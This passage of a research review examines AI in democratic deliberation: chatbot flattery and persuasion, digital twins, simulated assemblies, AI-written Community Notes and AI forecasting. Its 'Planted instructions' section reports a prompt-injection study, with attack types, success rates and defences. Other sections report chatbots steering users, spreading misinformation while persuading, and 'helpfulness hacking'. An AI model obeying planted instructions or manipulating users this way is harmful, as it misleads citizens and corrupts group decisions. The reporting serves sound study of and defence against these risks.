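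*Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a third experiment in which some chatbots gave facts and others only agreed or disagreed. One-sided facts accounted for most of the change in attitudes, while validation mainly made the conversation more enjoyable. Removing the compliments but keeping the one-sided facts would therefore leave the more harmful part of the problem in place.

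These sycophantic chatbots were instructed to validate people, and ordinary ones may do less harm. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) report in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* that standard models had no effect on attitudes in Rathje and colleagues' work. They ran their own experiment with 1,500 people and 30 decisions, from investing money to supporting a public policy. Their ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, giving 63% more arguments for the user's initial leaning than against it. Yet it narrowed the gap between people who leaned in opposite directions by 0.22 standard deviations. Of 249 researchers who made predictions about the result, 82% expected the gap to widen. Even a chatbot instructed to be more sycophantic didn't push people further apart than having no chatbot.

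Conlon and Schwardmann think people learned something from the chatbot and adjusted for its flattery. The effect didn't depend on how long people chatted or how many questions the chatbot asked, which counts against the idea that the chatbot just gave them time to reflect.

In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) found a less encouraging result when people tried to discover the rule behind sequences of numbers. An ordinary chatbot had the same effect as one instructed to confirm the user's guess, and both left people with unwarranted certainty. The two findings are consistent if an ordinary chatbot helps when it provides facts the user lacked, and harms when it only provides examples that fit the user's theory. Li and colleagues' chatbot provided no facts to offset any flattery, so it relied on an instruction not to flatter.

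### Persuasion

A chatbot can also argue openly for one side. In *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned people to talk to an AI that supported one of the two leading candidates in the 2024 US, 2025 Canadian or 2025 Polish election. The conversations changed people's preferences more than video adverts typically do.

The chatbots persuaded people mainly by making many factual claims. David Rand, a senior researcher on the project, told AIhub that the claims weren't always accurate, and that even accurate ones can mislead by omission (*AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction*, 2026). *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, in Science News, describes a companion study in which the most persuasive chatbots gave the most information and also the most misinformation.

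These were controlled experiments in which participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), whereas real voters can end the conversation. But people in a public consultation might be easier to influence, because they would expect the organiser's chatbot to be neutral. Li and colleagues' chatbot was neutral because its written instructions made it so, and an organiser or vendor could change such instructions without participants noticing. Publishing the instructions, as Li and colleagues did, at least lets outsiders inspect them.

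### Telling reflection from steering

A chatbot prompts reflection if it helps people work out what they think, whatever they conclude. It steers them if it moves them towards a conclusion that its designer chose or that the model tends towards. A chatbot can still steer people by asking questions, since a question can contain an argument. Even Li and colleagues allowed their chatbot to raise an opposing consideration itself.

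Less extreme views and warmer feelings towards opponents don't guarantee that people have reflected. Hruschka and Appel (2026) had 1,035 US adults chat with a bot about either a polarised political issue or an unrelated topic. The two political bots both argued against the participant's view, and both left people less extreme. One of them also accepted other views and asked questions, and its users felt warmer towards people who disagreed with them. So a bot built to argue can produce results that researchers might take as signs of reflection.

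In Li and colleagues' experiment, the chatbot didn't seem to push opinion in one direction any more than writing or watching a video did. Opinion shifted against facial recognition and the Medicaid requirement by similar amounts in all three conditions. During the seven-minute activity, 30% of chatbot users changed their rating, compared with 23% of writers and 17% of people watching the video. By the end of the group discussion, people in all three conditions had moved about equally far, so the chatbot seems to have made people change their minds earlier but not more.

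But an average can hide steering towards the middle. Suppose that 50 supporters drop from 7 to 6 and 50 opponents rise from 1 to 2. The average stays at 4, although the chatbot has moved all 100 people. A Financial Times analysis, excerpted by The Living Library, found that mainstream chatbots push people at both extremes towards moderate views that are closer to those of experts. The moderate position was right of centre for Grok and left of centre for GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek. To detect such steering, a study has to report changes separately for people who started with different views. Li and colleagues' chatbot passes a simpler test, since its users' views ended up about as extreme as those of people who watched the video.

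A better study would run the same session with models from several developers, and with versions secretly instructed to favor each side. If people's conclusions depended on which supposedly neutral model they got, the models would be influencing those conclusions. The biased versions would show whether the study could detect such influence. Researchers could also trace how many of the arguments people made in the group came from the chatbot. Another condition could give people the same opposing arguments as plain text, because Li and colleagues' writers received questions but no counterarguments. Their trial can't separate the value of the conversation from the value of the hint.

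Participants' ratings can't settle whether a chatbot is neutral. Most participants in Li and colleagues' study rated the chatbot as neutral, but participants in Rathje and colleagues' study also saw no bias in chatbots that were flattering them.

### How long the effects last

The benefits of AI-guided reflection have not been shown to last. Before the group discussion in Li and colleagues' study, participants who used the chatbot reported understanding their opponents' reasons better than the other participants did. After ten minutes of discussion, that advantage was no longer statistically clear, and the study ended there. Argyle and colleagues contacted their participants again nearly three months later and found no remaining effect. Enríquez reports mixed results after a month, with little carry-over to issues that people hadn't discussed with the chatbot.

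There is better evidence that persuasion lasts. About a third of the effect Lin and colleagues measured remained more than a month later. In Walter's *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization*, a chatbot that argued for moderate positions on US support for Ukraine cut polarisation by about 20 percentage points, and the effect persisted at a one-month follow-up.

Sycophancy may also have lasting effects. In five studies, one lasting three weeks, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues found that sycophantic AI changed how people approached their closest relationships (*Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying Over Time*). Close relationships differ from political discussions with strangers, but citizens who find other people tiring are less likely to take part in those discussions.

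A short-lived improvement could be enough for a single assembly, because it only has to last until the members vote. To show that these tools make people better at deliberating, researchers would need to bring participants back weeks later and have them discuss a new issue without the chatbot.

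## Can AI models stand in for citizens?

Few people will spend even ten minutes thinking about each question their government decides. Some researchers therefore propose that a digital twin could take part on a person's behalf. A digital twin is an AI model set up to predict or express the views of a particular person or group. It would use someone's survey answers, writing or past votes to predict what they think about a new question, then vote or argue accordingly. Millions of people could then be represented in a debate without attending it.

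César Hidalgo introduced a version of this idea in 2018 under the name "augmented democracy". Its main attraction is that a person's digital twin could judge policies one at a time. Someone who votes for a party gets all of its policies, including the ones they dislike, because hardly anyone has time to judge several hundred proposals separately.

### Twins, personas and party models

Researchers use the term "digital twin" for several things. A twin of an individual uses that person's answers, and anyone can check it by asking the person. A persona is based only on a description, such as a 26-year-old liberal man with a master's degree in Rio de Janeiro, and predicts what somebody like that would say. A twin of a party combines the records of many politicians, who may disagree with one another.

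In the doctoral thesis *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, Gudiño-Rosero (2026) tested how well models predict individual choices. During Brazil's 2022 presidential election, 267 volunteers made 8,719 choices between pairs of policies from the candidates' programmes. Gudiño-Rosero and colleagues trained six language models on the choices of half the volunteers and tested them on those of the other half. The best model predicted 77% of choices correctly and the next three about 70%, compared with 50% for guessing.

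The models in this test had only demographic details about the people whose choices they predicted, which makes them personas, though the thesis calls them twins. They still mostly did better than assuming that left-wingers always pick Lula's policies and right-wingers always pick Bolsonaro's. All six models predicted liberals better than conservatives, and graduates better than non-graduates.

Twins with more information do somewhat better. The Twin-2K-500 benchmark contains over 2,000 people's answers to 500 questions each. According to *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026), the benchmark's basic twins predicted further answers with 71.7% accuracy. People don't always give the same answer twice, so this accuracy should be judged against their own consistency. The twins reached about 88% of it, which implies that people matched their earlier answers about 82% of the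 time.

*Synthetic Personalities* (2026) describes AI models of individual people, called digital twins, that were built from interviews and surveys. On a large US social survey, the twins matched people's answers 86% as well as people matched their own answers when asked again. Twins built from demographics alone reached 74%, so most of the score didn't depend on asking people what they thought. In economic games, the score was only 66%.

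### Why average accuracy misleads

Suppose 800 of a town's 1,000 residents want to keep a park open at night, and the 200 who live beside it want it closed. Software that predicts "open" for everybody is right for 80% of residents but wrong for all 200 neighbors. If the same people are in the minority on the next question and the software predicts the majority view again, it will be wrong about them again.

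Uneven errors can also reverse a result. Suppose 520 residents support a bus lane and 480 oppose it. If twins are right about 70% of the supporters and 91% of the opponents, their overall accuracy is again 80%, but the bus lane loses by 407 votes to 593.

Real models make errors of this kind. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) tested whether models could predict people's personality traits from their writing, and found that many models' predictions stayed close to the population average. Such predictions have a low average error because most people are near the average, but they reveal little about the individual. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) recommends deciding what evidence a use requires before testing begins. For voting, that evidence should include accuracy for each group and on questions where opinion is closely divided.

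### Replacing one step of a discussion

*Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (Jarrett, Pîslar et al., 2025) argues that a representative is good enough if the group ends up with an outcome that is equally good for its members, even if the representative doesn't copy a person's every word. The researchers tested this on the Habermas Machine, which already predicts how participants would rank its drafts. In their test, a model also wrote the participants' critiques of the draft statement, based on their written opinions.

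The researchers trained models on critiques from 1,828 people and tested them on 462 others. Replacing everyone's critiques with ones written by models without this training made the final statements significantly worse for the participants. Using the trained models' critiques instead caused little or no loss. However, no participant rated these statements; another model estimated how much participants would agree with them.

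The outcome can also be a poor guide to how well a model represents any one person. When the researchers replaced only one person's critique with a model's, untrained models still lowered that person's estimated agreement with the final statement. But a second AI judge, which compared the statements, rated them about equally good whichever model had written the critique. Jarrett and colleagues think the likely reason is that the mediator tends to disregard unusual critiques. A model that represents someone badly could therefore go unnoticed if the mediator ignores that person's critique. In one example, a participant worried that a severe wealth tax would drive rich people abroad. The larger trained model raised the same worry, while the smaller one wrote that it agreed with the draft and that it thought the draft captured the nuances well.

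### Simulated discussions

A more ambitious proposal is to simulate the whole discussion. In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, Jang, Min and colleagues (2026) first checked whether AI personas start with the same opinions as the public. They asked 640 Korean personas eight two-option policy questions from national surveys. With the main model, GPT-6-sol, the personas' support for an option differed from the public's by 31 percentage points on average. Predicting an even split on every question would have given an average error of 9 points.

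Adding a life story to each persona's demographic details didn't help. The personas were also too alike. When they answered the original questionnaire, two personas of the same sex, age group, education and region chose the same pair of options about 46% of the time, compared with 4% to 8% for real people.

The personas then debated in groups of six, and between 35% and 50% of them changed sides. Most of this movement evidently didn't depend on anyone else's arguments. Jang and colleagues ran a control in which each persona saw only its own messages, and in five of the six models they tested, groups ended up in nearly the same place as they had after debating.

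A test against a real event went no better. In 2017 a South Korean deliberative poll considered whether to resume building two nuclear reactors. Among participants who took a side, support for resuming was 57.0% at first, 59.3% after they had studied the issue and 59.2% after three days of discussion. Jang and colleagues simulated the poll with 498 agents built from real respondents' records. The agents' initial support for resuming ranged from 29% to 89% depending on the model. After the simulated discussion, a majority of agents favored stopping under all six models, even though every model gave the real result when prompted for it directly.

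The agents also tended to discount other participants' arguments. In every model, fewer agents switched sides when an argument came from another participant than when the same argument had no source. When the researchers attributed the argument to the agent itself, 81% to 93% switched. These agents had only five facts about each respondent, and their discussion was much thinner than the real one, so agents with more information and a fuller discussion might do better.

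### The deliberative deficit

*The Deliberative Deficit* (Flechtner, 2026) compares discussions among AI agents with human discussions on 12 topics from real citizens' assemblies. The study covers 1,980 runs with five agents each, and 1,320 of those runs included a discussion. The agents scored about as well as people on respect, justification and engagement.

They did worse on the Deliberative Reason Index, which measures whether people who share concerns also tend to share conclusions. Participants rate a list of considerations and rank some policies. For each pair of people, the researchers calculate how closely their ratings correlate and how closely their rankings do. The gap is the difference between the two correlations, and

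DRI = 1 − 2 × (average gap over all pairs)

If two people's ratings correlate at 0.8 and their rankings at 0.2, their gap is 0.6. If every pair had this gap, the index would be −0.2. Two people who disagree about everything can have a gap of zero, so agreement alone doesn't raise the index.

| Measure | Human assemblies | AI groups told to follow deliberative norms |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in the index after discussion | 0.099 | 0.029 |
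| Average distance between members' views before | 18.8 | 6.5 |
| Change in that distance after discussion | −1.2 | +0.3 |

The AI groups did best on a practical question about a bridge and scored lower on ethically contested topics such as begging. They also started out about a third as diverse as human groups. This is partly to be expected, since most groups were five copies of one model with identical instructions and no deliberate randomness. Groups that mixed models from different companies scored only slightly higher on diversity, at about 9.5.

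A small pilot is more relevant to digital twins. Flechtner sorted real participants' survey answers into five clusters per topic and gave each agent the outlook of one cluster. This made the groups more diverse than human ones (27.7), but the index did not improve. The agents moved closer on considerations but not on policies, whereas people had moved further on policies. The pilot covered only three topics, and each cluster got one seat whatever its size. On two of the topics, one cluster contained a single participant, who therefore got a fifth of the seats.

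### Twins of political parties

Politicians leave more evidence of their views than most citizens do. For another part of the thesis, Gudiño-Rosero and colleagues built agents for 138 Swiss lawmakers from their votes and speeches between 2003 and 2023. They then simulated discussions within six parties about 12 proposals that went to a popular vote between 2024 and 2026. They used each lawmaker's actual vote on the proposal as the agent's starting position, rather than having the model predict it.

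An AI mediator drafted four short statements for the party, the agents rated and criticised them, and the mediator revised the best one. After five rounds, the researchers compared the results with the party's press release by counting how many of the party's factions each text represented well, according to the agents. They had sorted each party's lawmakers into factions using voting records. They repeated the comparison with ratings based on what the lawmakers had said in speeches about the proposals.

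| Party | Proposals on which the AI statements represented more factions | Same test, based on speeches | Correlation between the two kinds of rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social Democrats | 10 of 12 | 7 of 9 | 0.68 |
| Greens | 9 of 12 | 7 of 8 | 0.54 |
| The Centre | 9 of 10 | 6 of 7 | 0.25 |
| The Liberals | 9 of 10 | 3 of 7 | 0.43 |
| Swiss People's Party | 7 of 11 | 5 of 8 | 0.22 |
| Evangelical People's Party | 3 of 7 | 1 of 3 | – |

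The first column of results favors the AI, because the mediator revised its statements to suit the same agents that later rated them. Press offices also have a different aim, since they write to persuade voters and often want the party to look united. The speech-based test is fairer, and the Liberals' advantage mostly disappears in it. A language model produced both kinds of rating, so it would be worth asking some of the 138 lawmakers what they think of the statements.

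### Planted instructions

Prompt injection means planting instructions in a text in the hope that a model reading it will follow them. The thesis tests this on models that write consensus statements, but not on the lawmaker agents. The researchers took opinions from the Habermas Machine experiments and, in each group of about five people, replaced one person's opinion with an attack. For example, on whether Scotland should leave the UK, one attack was an instruction to drop the task and explain why leaving was beneficial.

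Attacks in favour of a policy turned 58% of the statements that had opposed it, and 79% of the ambiguous ones, into statements of support. An evenly balanced debate is therefore the easiest to manipulate. Blunt orders and claims that agreement was impossible worked better than emotional appeals or invented statistics. All seven models were fairly small, and stronger ones may be less vulnerable.

Gudiño-Rosero and colleagues then added defences to one model, Llama 3.1 8B, and measured how often its statements still took the wrong side:

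| Defence | Statements with the wrong position |
|---|---|
| None | 57.9% |
| A second model detects and deletes attacks | 47.7% |
| The same, with each opinion reduced to a position and bullet points | 41.6% |
| The same, with training to count positions before writing | 20.2% |

The detector caught over 99% of the attacks and deleted no genuine opinions, yet it removed only about a sixth of the errors. Most of the remaining errors must have had another cause, probably that the model was bad at working out what the majority thought. Training the model to count helped much more. But the full defence changed the position of about 15% of statements when there was no attack. Attackers can also study any public detector.

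Twins that read one another's arguments would be exposed to the same attacks. If a million of them ran on the same model, one well-written sentence might sway them all.

### Displaying disagreement

Some systems use simulated people to show policymakers why a question is contested, and not to settle it. Mayoral-Macau, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *KITA AI*, describe one that they designed around needs expressed by United Nations officials. It works in three steps:

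1. A model reads a policy scenario and proposes a cast of affected people, each with a demographic profile and a set of values. The user can also choose them.
2. The personas propose policies and object to one another's. Each objection has to quote the argument it attacks, and it stands if nobody answers it. The software keeps a map of which arguments survive.
3. Separate reports assess the surviving proposals by different standards, such as the UN's Sustainable Development Goals.

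If the personas disagree, the system reports the disagreement as a finding, along with the reasons for each position. An official could learn from this that farmers and fishers object to the same dam for different reasons. But if the first step leaves out a group, the system can't report that group's objections. Mayoral-Macau and colleagues say that the results are not consultations with the population and that experts should interpret them. *OmouAI* (2026), a similar tool in which the user argues alongside the personas, isn't meant to make decisions either.

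### Limited and binding uses

Simulated participants are most useful where a mistake would do little harm. An organiser could run a new procedure with a thousand of them to find confusing instructions or software faults before inviting real people. Jarrett and colleagues intend their representatives for this kind of simulation, and insist that people must evaluate its output. The Korean results suggest that such a simulation can't predict how people's opinions will change.

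Simulations could also help an assembly's organisers find missing views. The organisers could compare the arguments personas produce with those members have raised, and ask members whether any of the new ones matter. Members would lose only a few minutes on a silly argument. Jang and colleagues favour this use over simulating the public, but they couldn't test it because their benchmarks recorded people's opinions, not their arguments. Personas can also serve as practice partners. *Agora* (Ravi, Yi and colleagues, 2026) uses personas based on real people's voices to teach people to find consensus.

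When people are absent from a public decision, an organiser can see that they are missing and go and look for them. If a twin casts a wrong vote in their name, it hides their absence. This weakens the best argument for letting twins cast binding votes, which is that most people are absent from public decisions anyway, so a twin that is right three quarters of the time might seem better than nothing. Gudiño-Rosero adds that people who trust their twins may stop following politics, and that a government could use the detailed political profiles behind the twins to monitor or manipulate citizens.

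Even a perfect twin would reflect only what a person thinks before hearing the arguments. Support for defending Taiwan nearly doubled during the weekend of discussion in Philadelphia, so twins built from the participants' first answers would have voted against a policy that most participants came to support.

Binding votes by twins would also need checking, and the obvious check would make the twins largely redundant. An organiser would ask a random sample of people how they wanted to vote and compare their answers with their twins', but a random sample of 1,000 is already enough to estimate public opinion to within about 3 percentage points. Twins add most when few people have answered, which is also when an organiser has too few real answers to tell whether the twins are right. In the Brazilian data, the choices of 13 volunteers explained about 30% of the variation in how popular the policies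 were with all 267, and adding a model's predictions raised this to about 75%. With 67 volunteers, the predictions added only 7 to 10 percentage points.

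## Can AI improve what a large group knows?

Someone could predict public opinion perfectly without knowing whether the public is right. Many questions before a council or parliament are partly factual, such as how many people would use a night bus or whether a video of a ballot count shows fraud.

### Independent errors

Suppose 100 residents each guess how many passengers a new night bus would carry. Each guess is typically off by 100, some too high and some too low, and nobody's mistake depends on anyone else's. The average of the guesses will typically be off by only 10, because errors in opposite directions cancel. Averaging n such guesses divides the typical error by √n.

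Suppose all the residents ask the same chatbot and copy its answer, which is off by 30. Most of them now have a better answer, but the group has a worse one, because 100 identical errors don't cancel out. A council that judged the chatbot by how much it helped each person would overlook the group's loss of accuracy.

Most people would rely on the chatbot only partly. If σ is one person's typical error and ρ is the correlation between any two people's errors, then

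typical error of the average = σ · √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

With σ at 100 and ρ at 0.25, the 100 residents' average is off by about 51. The average of a million residents would still be off by about 50, and so would the average of four independent residents. Past a certain size, a group gains more from adding a few people who think differently than from adding thousands who asked the same model.

A shared background can have the same effect without any AI. If all the residents drive to work, they may all underestimate demand for the bus. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes crowd forecasting as a way to cancel individual biases by combining diverse judgments.

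*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* cites a warning from Riedl and De Cremer that AI could make a group's thinking more uniform (homogenisation). The simulated Koreans in Jang and colleagues' study were much more alike than real people, which is some reason to take the warning seriously, but it doesn't show how much a chatbot's users come to resemble one another. An organiser could measure that by recording each person's answer before and after they consult a chatbot. The earlier answers would also be worth keeping because their errors are more likely to be independent.

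### How Community Notes works

The social network X runs a large fact-checking programme, Community Notes, that tries to get reliable information from a divided crowd. Volunteers write short notes that correct misleading posts or add context, and other volunteers rate each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. X shows a note to everybody only if people who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. This is bridging, like Polis's consensus score, but Community Notes places people along a continuous scale instead of sorting them into groups as Polis does.

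The programme began under the name Birdwatch, and Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, set out its algorithm. It predicts the rating that user u will give note n, where 1 means helpful and 0 means not helpful:

r̂ᵤₙ = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ · fₙ

Here μ is the general tendency to rate notes as helpful, iᵤ is how generous this rater is, and iₙ is how helpful the note is beyond that. The terms fᵤ and fₙ are the viewpoints of the rater and the note. Their product raises the predicted rating when the two are on the same side and lowers it when they are on opposite sides. The software finds the values that best reproduce all the ratings, without any labels for who is left-wing or right-wing, and the resulting viewpoint scale lines up closely with politics.

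The note's score is iₙ alone. In the 2022 version, X showed notes that scored at least 0.40 and labelled those at −0.08 or below as not helpful. To see how this works, suppose that μ + iᵤ is 0.5 for every rater, and that left-wing raters have a viewpoint of −1 and right-wing raters +1:

| Ratings | Note's viewpoint | Note's score | Shown? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 left-wing and 50 right-wing raters all say helpful | 0 | 0.50 | Yes |
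| 90 left-wing raters say helpful, 10 right-wing raters say not helpful | −0.50 | 0 | No |
| 100 left-wing raters say helpful, no right-wing rater has seen it | −0.42 | 0.08 | No |

The note in the middle row has 90% approval, enough to pass the programme's earlier threshold of 84%. But viewpoint alone accounts for all its ratings (0.5 + 0.5 on the left and 0.5 − 0.5 on the right), leaving nothing for the score to explain. The ratings in the bottom row could fit either a helpful note or a partisan one. The software attributes them mostly to viewpoint because it penalises large values five times more heavily for the score than for viewpoint. A note therefore needs support from both sides to score well.

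Wojcik and colleagues tested the algorithm by showing Twitter users misleading posts with or without notes. People who saw a note chosen by the algorithm were 41% less likely to agree with the post than people who saw no note. For notes chosen by the 84% rule, the reduction was 22%. In a later, larger survey, the reduction for the algorithm's notes was 26%.

The score measures approval across viewpoints, not truth. The notes that X shows seem mostly accurate. Allen and colleagues examined notes about COVID-19 vaccines and found 97% of them entirely accurate, as cited in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026). But *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025) found in simulations that biased raters can make the algorithm miss many helpful notes and can lower the quality of those it publishes.

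Missing notes are the more visible problem. *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (DiResta, 2026) describes an example from the 2026 Los Angeles mayoral election, when influencers used screenshots of changing vote counts as evidence of fraud. The Associated Press, California's governor and law enforcement disputed the claim. People and bots submitted notes, but none got enough support to appear. If only one side accepts a true correction, its ratings are like those in the middle row of the table, and the formula scores it the same way as propaganda.

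### Notes written by AI

X admitted the first AI note writer on 2 September 2025. People still do all the rating, a division of labour that Li, De and colleagues (2025) had proposed in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*. They argued that trust in the notes comes from who evaluates them and not from who drafts them. (Three of them worked on Community Notes at X.)

AI accounts came to write more than half of the notes shown to the public within a year. Early on, eight AI accounts wrote 5% to 10% of these notes each day, according to a Tow Center analysis in the Columbia Journalism Review. The news site Indicator found that eight AI contributors wrote 50.3% of them in the first three weeks of May 2026. By September, six accounts wrote 55%, and DiResta (2026), in *Briefing*, reported that X ran all six. They use Community Writer, a program that X has released as open source.

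R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes*, which covers September 2025 to March 2026, found that 18.0% of AI notes reached the public, compared with 8.9% of human notes. These rates don't show on their own that AI notes are better, because AI writers choose from posts that users have already flagged, while people can write about any post.

Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, compared AI and human notes more closely by running their own AI writer for three months and looking at human notes on the same posts. X published 13.1% of the AI's notes and 18.0% of the human ones. The AI could not see a post until enough users had flagged it, so its notes were usually newer than the human notes on the same post, which put it at a disadvantage because older notes collect more ratings. When Li and Bakker counted only raters who had judged every note on a post, the AI notes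 scored slightly higher (0.21 against 0.18).

Individual ratings were also higher for the AI notes than for the human notes. On a scale from 0 to 1, the difference was about 0.10 among left-leaning and neutral raters, but only about 0.01 among right-leaning raters, who rated the human notes lowest.

Raters' comments suggest that AI is weak at judging whether a post needs a note. In R Street's data, raters said the post didn't need a note in half of their "not helpful" ratings of AI notes, compared with 42% for human notes. One AI note correctly identified where a meme character came from, but the post was only a joke.

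### Speed and the supply of raters

AI has sped up the writing of notes more than their approval. Miller and colleagues, who work on the programme, report that the Community Writer submitted first on 60% of the posts that both it and somebody else addressed in June 2026. A tenth of the posts in its largest feed reached it within nine minutes of publication. But notes then need ratings, and R Street found that the median wait for a verdict was about six hours for both AI and human notes. Most notes never get a verdict, and in the autumn of 2026, 88% remained labelled "Needs More Ratings".

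The Community Writer uses raters' time sparingly, producing 52% of the visible notes in June with only 22% of the ratings. It does this by discarding most of its drafts. That month it drafted about 240,000 notes, submitted about 40,000 and got about 3,600 published. It also deletes a submitted note, sometimes after only three ratings, if a statistical model predicts that the note will fail.

This filtering saves effort, but it favors notes that raters like. Li, De and colleagues warn of "helpfulness hacking", in which a model trained to win good ratings learns to write notes that are persuasive but wrong. The published comparisons can't rule this out, because publication rates and ratings both measure what raters liked. An independent team could check by having professional fact-checkers judge a random sample of AI and human notes without knowing who wrote which.

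Accuracy also depends on what a bot can read. DiResta built one to correct rumours about the 2026 US midterm elections and found that state and local government websites often block automated visitors. An election official might use Facebook to explain a suspicious video, but the bot could not read the post, so it could not use the explanation until a journalist repeated the facts elsewhere. When a rumour is new, somebody still has to find out what happened.

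### What happens to the human writers

Miller and colleagues describe AI notes as an addition to human ones, because the daily number of visible notes rose by 86% in about a year. Combined with DiResta's figures, though, that increase implies that people are getting fewer notes published. For every 100 visible notes before the launch, there were 186 in September 2026. X's bots wrote 55% of those, or about 102, so people wrote at most 84. The two sources cover slightly different weeks, but that doesn't easily explain a fall of around 16%.

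AI may not be the main cause. Indicator reported that the number of people writing notes each month was already mostly falling in 2025, and *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (2025) found weaknesses in how the programme recruits and keeps authors. R Street found that people submitted a steady 54,000 to 70,000 notes a month up to March 2026, but AI wrote less than 13% of all notes then. Some human notes may now fail because an AI note on the same post came first.

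If human writers left, the programme would lose knowledge as well as notes. In June, 30% of posts with a visible note had no AI proposal, and Miller and colleagues say people do well on fast-changing topics and ones that need nuance. Another 42% had no human proposal. Miller and colleagues take this to mean that people saw the AI's note and were satisfied, but perhaps no human writer had noticed the post.

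The programme was also meant to take decisions about misinformation away from the company. Human raters can still reject anything X's bots write, and Miller and colleagues say these bots use the same public interface as outsiders' bots. DiResta points out that outsiders have to pay for X's data and its AI model, Grok, while X's engineers get both for free.

Relying on one company's bots brings back the problem of correlated errors. Both models that write notes for the Community Writer are versions of Grok, as is one of the models that screen the drafts, so a mistake that Grok makes consistently could pass both stages. Raters provide an independent check only if they read the sources themselves, and they add very little if they ask Grok whether the note is true.

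### AI forecasters

Forecasting gives a cleaner test of accuracy, because events eventually show who was right. The forecasting platform Metaculus runs tournaments in which bots and professional forecasters answer the same questions. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the best bots' score against the professionals, where zero is a tie and a negative number means the professionals won:

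| Season | Bots' score against professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

The latest gap is too small to distinguish from chance (p = 0.935). These scores compare a team of ten bots with a team of ten people. Individually, four professionals still beat every bot, but professionals took only six of the top ten places, down from nine in the spring.

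Other results are consistent with this. The Forecasting Research Institute announced in July 2026 that AI agents had probably reached parity with skilled human forecasters on its benchmark, ForecastBench. De Neufville (2026) reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that bots held five of the top ten places in the Metaculus Cup in August, including first. De Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, had written a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters. Alexander (2026) goes a little further in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* and says AI now equals or beats top human performance on traditional questions.

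Comparisons with larger crowds are trickier. In 2024, Schoenegger and colleagues found that 12 language models together forecast about as well as a human crowd, but *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) notes that the study used only 31 questions. Prediction markets, where people trade on outcomes, have an advantage because their prices keep reflecting news until the question is settled. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) therefore compares models without access to later news with the market price on the date their training ended.

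In that test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a Brier score of 0.273. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0, so lower is better. Answering 50% to every question would score 0.25, so a model without current information can do worse than that. Most of the systems that win tournaments are specialised, and Alexander thinks these are about six months ahead of ordinary chatbots.

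A citizens' assembly would need conditional forecasts, which most of those in the tournaments were not. Its members would want to know, for example, what will happen if the city builds a tram, and governments negotiating limits on AI would have similar questions. Alexander lists such forecasts among the field's open problems. They are hard to score because if the city never builds the tram, nobody learns whether the forecast was right.

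### Mixed groups of people and AI

Combining people with AI has not reliably produced better results than the best AI alone. In *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026) had people and models rank 30 technology projects by how much money they would raise on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter, before the fundraising ended. The human evaluators' rankings had correlations of 0.04 to 0.45 with the actual ranking, while the best model's had a correlation of 0.74. Neither averaged crowds nor mixed teams beat that model, but someone choosing a forecaster in advance would not have known which model would be best.

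Averaging AI and human forecasts can backfire when one is much less accurate than the other. If an AI's typical error is 10 and a person's is 30, and the errors are independent, an equal average is off by about 16, which is worse than the AI alone. If both are typically off by 10 and the errors are also independent, the average is off by about 7. On Kickstarter, the models were much more accurate than people, so including people's forecasts mostly added noise. On Metaculus, people and models are now about equally accurate, so averaging their forecasts should help if they make different mistakes. Metaculus could test this with the forecasts it already has.

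Adding more AI doesn't help by itself either. In the summer tournament, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.1 against the professionals, far below the team of the best ten. Having models discuss a question may be no better. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* describes a benchmark by Kaushal and Singh, who found that picking the best of several separate answers beat the best discussion method by a factor of six.

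X has also tried "collaborative notes", which an AI drafts and revises using human feedback. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) found that only 1.8% of these reached the public, compared with 14.1% of AI notes and 9.0% of human notes. Half of the collaborative notes had five raters or fewer, and a note effectively needs ten to appear, so the low rate is weak evidence about their quality. They may still be useful, because 76.5% of the posts they covered had no other note.

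### Proposed tools for checking claims

Some researchers want to use these methods well beyond X. *Design Sketches* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, proposes five tools that AI could make possible. Forethought calls them "early sketches".

The most familiar proposal would extend Community Notes to the whole internet. A reader who found a doubtful claim on any website would see a small card with context that a large majority of readers would find helpful. Forethought estimates that covering a tweet-length text would cost between 1 and 10 cents, which is trivial for anything with thousands of readers.

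Unlike the system on X, this one would use AI to predict which cards readers will approve of and show them before enough people have voted, to get cards out faster. The results on X suggest caution, since only about 9% of the notes that passed the Community Writer's filters in June were published. Many of the rest lacked ratings, and in R Street's data 89% of the AI notes that did get a verdict were rated helpful. But a web-wide system would have even more notes per rater, so it would have to rely more on its predictions.

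Reliability tracking would rate public figures instead of single claims. Software would collect a politician's or pundit's past statements and sort them into factual claims, predictions and promises. An LLM would check the factual claims against primary sources, the predictions against what happened, and the promises against what the person did. Readers could see that someone was reliable on trade, for example, but regularly overpromised on housing.

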